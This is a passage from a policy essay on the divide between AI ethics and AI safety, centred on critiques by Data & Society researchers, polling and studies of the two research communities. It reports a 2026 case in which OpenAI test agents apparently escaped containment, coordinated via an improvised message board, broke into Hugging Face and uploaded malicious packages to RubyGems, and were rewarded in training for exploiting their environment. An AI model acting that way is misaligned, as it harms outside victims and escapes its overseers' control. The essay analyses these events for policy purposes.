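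Reboot Democracy's Anirudh Dinesh sees "a chain of poor human decisions" instead, and suspects AI companies of using the alarm to sell their products. OpenAI's own report gives considerable support to his point about human decisions. Axios reports that an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff traced the alert to agents moving through the network and decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed.

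The choice of words matters legally. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up building the company's defence for it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, likewise fears that self-serving hype will lead regulators to choose the wrong fixes.

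The human decisions explain why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why hundreds of agents pursued an attack that no one had requested. An ordinary program with its safeguards switched off may leak data, but it doesn't usually search for another company to break into. Despite its title, Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* reports both considerable autonomy in the models and a failure of OpenAI's security. This combination is consistent with the sociotechnical account, which would lead one to expect it because an organisation keeps control of a system through staff, monitoring and software together. Evidence of human error therefore doesn't show that the organisation kept control.

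The agents carried out a fair part of the scenario that Haven had placed among thought experiments, finding and attacking weaknesses in a working company's systems. However, Hugging Face is not a power grid, its staff contained the attack, and OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model involved. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether people could regain control of a far more capable system. Haven had also written in 2023 that there was "currently" no evidence to justify a primary focus on such scenarios, so the events of 2026 do not show that she was wrong then. But under her own rule that policy should follow evidence of real harm, policy now has to deal with AI agents that break into outside systems, because such attacks already have victims.

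The case is also some evidence against Chen's low estimate of technical capability. OpenAI said the unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion, although its public model GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

### How an impact assessment works

Second, Haven claims that the same legal tools would address both present and future harms. One tool she recommends is the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system may affect and how, used to help decide whether and how to use the system. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) sets out a version for government staff. They identify the groups a system is likely to affect, plan how to consult them, and use what they hear to find risks and false assumptions before adopting the system.

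The consultation needs no technical knowledge. A session plan from the institute's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab allots an hour to discussion. Participants give their first reactions, then their hopes and concerns, and then their expectations about how the data is used, who can see it, how long the organisation keeps it, and what protects their community.

The lab tried this in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to find out whether cameras and image-recognition software could enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city drove a camera-equipped municipal vehicle around one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes, dumped rubbish, tents, and vehicles that people were living in. According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), many of the residents the lab consulted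 feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Residents also asked what the system was for and whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had pushed people into living in vehicles, which a test of the software's accuracy would not have covered.

While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page and there was an outcry. The city then dropped the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the assessment. Young and Kneese acknowledge that the article did more than their own work to make the city act. They write that assessments are "largely procedural" and rarely contain anything that compels an organisation to respond.

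Two more pilots, one on support for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and one on a wellness company's product in San Francisco, led to a similar conclusion. Participants identified risks such as retraumatising survivors and creating dependence on chatbots, but Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* warns that without outside pressure or a duty to act, assessment may become symbolic.

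### Which tools carry over to severe risks

An impact assessment works poorly in a case like OpenAI's. It begins by listing the people a system is likely to affect, and hardly anyone planning an internal hacking test would have listed Hugging Face's engineers. Companies also keep such tests secret, so communities and reporters cannot apply the pressure that worked in San José. An assessor could still ask who would suffer if containment failed, but answering that takes security expertise more than consultation.

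Testing before release looks like the easiest tool to carry over. Haven's example is research into whether AI models could help people create new poisons and biological weapons, from which researchers learned more about what the models could do. The example is good but fits poorly with her view that hypothetical threats are unfalsifiable. She also lists AI "hijacking critical infrastructure" among the threats these tools would help discover, though she earlier treated much the same danger as a thought experiment.

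The Hugging Face attack happened during a pre-release test, and its main driver was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applied only to products on their way to market would not have covered that prototype. More testing could create more chances of escape, unless the law also governs how developers contain and monitor their tests. In Scientific American, a researcher named Casper judged that OpenAI had not sandboxed or monitored its test well.

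Data & Society has studied red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, plan or organisation to find its weaknesses. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that most testers of generative AI gather a group, invite it to try to provoke bad behaviour from a model by typing prompts, and analyse the results. Members of the public who take part can only evaluate systems that companies have already built.

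Singh and colleagues argue that testers should also examine the organisation that builds a model, since red-teaming in other fields often exposes organisational gaps. They published this more than a year before OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. Prompting the model could not have revealed that weakness, but testing how staff respond to an alert might have. An earlier Data & Society brief, *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), adds that finding a vulnerability through red-teaming doesn't supply the missing regulation.

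Incident reporting should help against both kinds of harm. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki many months before the public did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

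But a reporting law helps only with the incidents it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. According to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill requires reports only of a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss-of-control scenario, and exempts anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exemption would probably have covered the attack.

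Haven also recommends a "human in the loop". OpenAI had people in the loop on 27 June, and they made the wrong decision. Human review is of limited use when the reviewers lack a clear rule for stopping or have reasons not to stop.

Her last tool is refusal, which means declining to use a system or withdrawing it. She calls it an "irreplaceable policy lever" for people worried about existential risk. OpenAI used refusal when it deactivated its prototype, but only after the damage was done. A hospital or a benefits office can refuse a product it is offered, but Hugging Face couldn't refuse OpenAI's test because nobody asked it. For refusal to work against severe risks, a public authority would need the power to stop a developer from training or testing a model, and Haven's statement doesn't go that far.

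Her second claim therefore holds for testing and reporting, as long as the law also covers systems inside the laboratory. Most of the harms she lists come from systems in use, but laws written only for those systems would not cover the laboratory, where the 2026 attacks began.

### Whose purposes an aligned system serves

An AI system can do exactly what its developer wants and still do harm, because the developer may want something bad. Haven's examples are systems that serve malign governments or pursue profit at the expense of democracy. Better alignment techniques cannot solve that problem. She also doubts that anyone could align AI with "the best outcomes for humanity", since people disagree about what is best. She wants Congress to require developers to consult communities throughout a system's life, and in some cases to put public input ahead of their business interests.

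The argument is sound but incomplete, and the 2026 attack partly illustrates it. OpenAI alone decided to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and the people who bore the risk had no say. But the agents also did things that OpenAI did not want, and a public vote on the test's purpose would not have kept the agents within the test. Deciding democratically what AI is for achieves little if developers cannot make systems follow the decision, so answering Haven's question about purposes would still leave the technical problem to solve.

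If humanity has no single best outcome, public participation will produce conflicting answers, and someone has to choose among them. Haven says participation improves decisions when organisers do it well, but doesn't say who should settle the disagreements.

### What the public wants

Haven told the senators that most Americans were concerned about issues such as AI in hiring, healthcare and privacy, and that lawmakers should respond to those concerns "rather than to unverifiable risks". Polls from 2026 test the claim about public concern only indirectly, because their questions were about the speed of AI development, not particular harms. Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls on the pace of AI in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

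| Pollster, 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
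| The Economist/YouGov, October | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The question's wording affected the results. Quinnipiac mentioned safety in its question and got the highest figure, while CBS asked more neutrally about speed and got the lowest. The Fox poll shows that a majority of registered voters were uneasy about the pace before the summer's attacks. None of these polls establishes that people fear extinction, since they may want slower development because they worry about their jobs.

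Quinnipiac's question comes closest to the risks that Haven wanted lawmakers to put second. Asked about "powerful AI systems", 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing them until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. But the question did not specify which dangers an evaluation should look for. People can worry about a biased hiring tool and a powerful future system at once, and respondents to these questions did not have to choose which Congress should deal with first.

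## The label "AI safety" and the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

Politicians can use the word "safety" without specifying a danger, as Quinnipiac's pollsters did. On 1 November 2023, in a speech timed to Britain's AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris said that policy had to deal with threats both to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and institutions. President Biden had just signed an executive order that combined protections in housing, work and education with technical rules for the most advanced models. Many advocacy groups applauded the attention to present harms.

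Brian J. Chen, Data & Society's policy director, was warier. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) grants that the broad definition is smart politics, because governing means holding interest groups together. But he fears that a coalition built on safety will settle for standards, audits and reporting requirements, which would not address the constant surveillance and the decline of worker power that, in his view, make AI profitable. For instance, an auditor might certify that a warehouse's monitoring software treats all workers alike, even though it still watches them all day. Chen agrees that AI should be safe and praises the people who work on privacy and bias, but he wants critics of AI to resist the shared label.

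### The comparison with police reform

Chen supports the argument with a historical analogy from *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and spoke of a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". As Chen summarises Murakawa, this wording made violence by the police and the courts seem legitimate as long as officials followed the law. Reformers turned from ending violence to modernising police departments, and many later activists could only ask whether the state searched, arrested and imprisoned people by fair procedures. The reformers meant to advance racial equality, but Chen holds that their work helped fill America's prisons.

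The analogy is strongest on procedure. Once a regulator sets a standard, a company that meets it can more easily defend a practice that people oppose for other reasons. If an auditor finds that a facial recognition system is equally accurate for everyone, the system becomes harder to oppose, even for someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds at all. Data & Society researchers later encountered a similar problem when they found that impact assessments rarely compel an organisation to respond.

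The part about prisons applies less well to AI. Police reform gave money and authority to the institution that was doing the harm, whereas AI regulation usually gives a public body authority over private companies. The parallel would be closer if companies wrote the standards or ran the audits. The wording of a right in the 1940s can also explain only part of the growth in prison numbers. The steepest rise began in the 1970s, a generation after Truman, and harsher drug laws and longer sentences contributed to it.

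The American safety bureaucracy that Chen expected hardly had time to form before President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The federal measurement agency NIST later dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, according to MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members*.

### AI safety as a community

Drawing on a then-forthcoming paper, Chen suggested that "AI safety" might name a community rather than a concept. Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published that paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in April 2024. They trace the community to concern about existential risk and to the related ideas of effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future should count for more than present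 concerns.

Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities through which the community grows: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another and that the people involved share moral convictions and methods of producing knowledge. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to such causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept its influence. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise one another to play down their links to effective altruism.

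This account helps explain how a small group became influential, and journalists outside Data & Society's circle have noticed the same pattern. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics.

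Where they published gives some reason to doubt that it is. Their paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) argues that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. The editors collected papers that had struggled to get published elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors were open about this, and their reason was understandable, since earlier reviewers had discouraged the contributors from naming power. Still, people on a safety forum could defend their separate institutions in much the same way.

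Some contributors drew stronger conclusions from the community's origins. Émile Torres, who used to work on AI safety, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies grew out of a set of utopian ideologies, some of whose adherents look forward to replacing humanity with a superior species. Metcalf said that for believers, existential risk is "humans continuing to exist". That may be true of some transhumanists, but not of everyone who worries about extinction. The worry is also older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. Neither the origins of the belief in existential risk nor Altman's motives can settle whether the belief is true.

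### Rejecting the word or redefining it

Eight months after Chen's essay, the institute tried to broaden the meaning of "AI safety" instead. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) recommends reading for people who want AI to be safe and suspect that technical work alone will not achieve this. Its first item is "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a *Science* article in which Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that the prevailing technical agenda leaves open what companies should be accountable for and how to govern a technology that could transform society.

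The next item is a finding in which the National AI Advisory Committee, on which Haven sat, warned that a narrow view of AI safety produces "an incomplete view of safe AI systems". The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute to study broader societal concerns as well as the engineering of models, and asked the government to fund more empirical research on testing. Other items draw on safety engineering, where investigators of plane crashes have long examined crews and organisations as well as machinery.

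The list also includes the paper by Ahmed and colleagues and a brief that Chen co-wrote, so whoever compiled it evidently saw no contradiction. If Chen objects only to weak remedies, a broad idea of safety that gave workers more power and let people refuse a system could satisfy him. But the definition he criticised in 2023 was already broad. Harris had named present harms, and Chen thought uniting both camps under the word "safety" might still weaken demands for structural change. The committee's "expansive" safety is open to the same objection.

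Chen wrote under his own name and the institute published the list, so the two need not agree. But anyone who holds both positions has to explain how to keep a broad definition from shrinking into routine audits. The redefinition also has to overcome the way people already use the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simplest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but at odds with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk.

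Data & Society worked within an institution that used the label "AI safety". NIST (2024) named it among the first members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium on 7 February 2024, less than three months after Chen's essay. Other members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Joining did not oblige Data & Society to accept a narrow meaning of safety, and a month later it signed the joint letter asking the commerce secretary to keep the meaning broad.

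Data & Society is missing from NIST's current list, updated on 20 October 2026, and NIST gives no reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the AFL-CIO's technology institute are missing too. But the National Fair Housing Alliance is still listed, and the Future of Life Institute has been added since 2024, so the changes do not follow a simple political pattern.

### Measuring the divide

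Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how separate the two camps are, using 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors by the keywords in their papers and checked who had written with whom. About 83 percent of co-authorships stayed within one camp. Their figures imply that the share would have been about half if people had picked their co-authors regardless of camp.

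The 83 percent figure hides a large middle group. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed because they had used keywords from both lists. Their percentages are consistent only if every co-authorship joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each, so they must have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned them to one of the two camps. But one keyword from the other list was enough to make an author mixed, so 51 percent probably overstates the share of authors who work on both subjects.

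Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors account for 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two camps. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent. So most of the concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network and would exist without a divide between ethics and safety.

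Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers rather than their authorship. They gathered papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and a similar number from safety researchers. A language model scored 3,536 of these on how much each one discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. The scores divided the papers into four categories.

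| Category | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field in any depth nor combines the two | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Combines concerns without debating the other field's positions | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Debates the other field and combines concerns | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
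| Radical confrontation | Debates the other field and rejects its framing | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The first row sounds worse than it is because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the dispute. Their scores don't show whether a researcher refused to address it or whether it was irrelevant to their work. Someone writing about how to make an image classifier cope with noise, for example, has no particular reason to discuss racial justice.

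The small categories are more informative, although they rest on few papers and on scores that the researchers often disagreed with at first. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing. Bridging papers most often dealt with human values, with roughly a third covering moral reasoning and about a quarter covering training models on human preferences. Confrontational papers covered these subjects at similar rates, often to question whether developers can combine conflicting values into a single target. No paper in either group dealt with robustness against attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers covered.

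In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that existential risk should not define the safety field. They examined 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest category dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an AI agent modifying its own code. This supports a broad use of the label. But they searched academic databases for words such as "safe" and "robust" and left out the forums that Ahmed and colleagues had studied. The two teams were largely describing different groups of people who use the same label. Data & Society can work with the engineers in one group and criticise the political influence of the other without contradicting itself.

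### Other critics of existential-risk narratives

AlgorithmWatch's view is close to Haven's. In the 2025 position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but refuse to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as general as a person's. They mainly criticize a longtermist calculation. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would save a billion lives on average, a benefit no hospital or civil rights law could match. They object that experts' guesses about unprecedented events are not measured frequencies, and that governments should not trade away people's rights on the basis of such calculations.

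These are good objections to longtermism, but the case for preventing extinction does not depend on future generations. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which would be urgent under most moral views. The remaining uncertainty is about the 1 percent estimate.

Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a threat to civilisation. Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger accumulative existential risk, as distinct from a sudden AI takeover. If the danger is real, people who fear extinction have their own reason to deal with present harms, and the choice between the two priorities becomes less stark. Müller and Spielkamp acknowledge that their argument about neglected routes needs more empirical research.

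Alex Hanna and Emily Bender are more confrontational. Bender co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, which the March 2023 letter cited. She and her co-authors replied that regulators should deal with the exploitative practices of AI companies instead of imagined future minds. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that "AGI" has no settled meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement with Microsoft set the test at $100 billion in profit. They say promises of AGI help executives avoid accountability and politicians justify limits on regulation. The essay appeared in a series that Tech Policy Press produced with Data & Society, but neither Hanna nor Bender belongs to the institute.

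Their complaint about definitions has held up better than their account of the technology. They describe a chatbot as a program proficient at one thing, predicting words, and treat autonomous scientific work as part of the myth. Thirteen months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on another company. "Predicting words" may still describe how the underlying models produce text, but it is a poor basis for judging what agents built on them can do.

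Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared DAIR's research philosophy with a text by people who fear extinction and a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development. They accuse all three camps of treating the future as fixed, and say that some critical scholars regard reform as futile. This criticism doesn't fit DAIR well, since by their own account its researchers imagine technologies that communities can reshape or refuse. It fits Chen's 2023 essay better, which argues that even well-meant safety reforms risk strengthening the system they were supposed to change.

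The institute itself turned more towards the promises made for AI. Data & Society's *Myths of AI* (2025) introduces a series of policy briefs meant to counter exaggerated claims, and mentions prosperity, productivity, geopolitical strength and climate science as benefits enthusiasts expect. This was a sensible target when Washington was promoting AI more than warning about it. However, doubts about the benefits do not carry over to the dangers, because a technology could fall short of economic expectations and still be very good at breaking into computers.

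### Whether events have overtaken the sceptics

In September 2026, Futrelle argued in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, that it was too late to keep denying AI's risks. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he cited one on RubyGems, a code repository relied on across the software industry. The researchers who uncovered it said OpenAI's agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions "benign".

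Futrelle also quotes the personal judgements of two people who know the technology well. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, felt the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent.

The best reply is that people can put present harms first without denying that AI could be dangerous. In an article on Data & Society's reading list, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf had already counted cheaper cyberattacks among present harms. Khlaaf argued that a society unable to prevent these harms is badly prepared to control anything worse. On that view, the attacks of 2026 are a present harm that governments failed to deal with in time.

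This reply does not work for every critic of AI safety. In 2024 Ahmed told Hendrix that policymakers who listen to people talking about speculative risks have less time for problems with testable solutions, and spoke of the "manufactured urgency of AI safety". Human extinction is still speculative, but agents escaping their developers' control no longer are, and governments would have benefited from preparing for them earlier. Futrelle recommends aggressive regulation. Chen could agree, though he would probably still ask whether the new rules changed who holds power over AI or only how companies test it.
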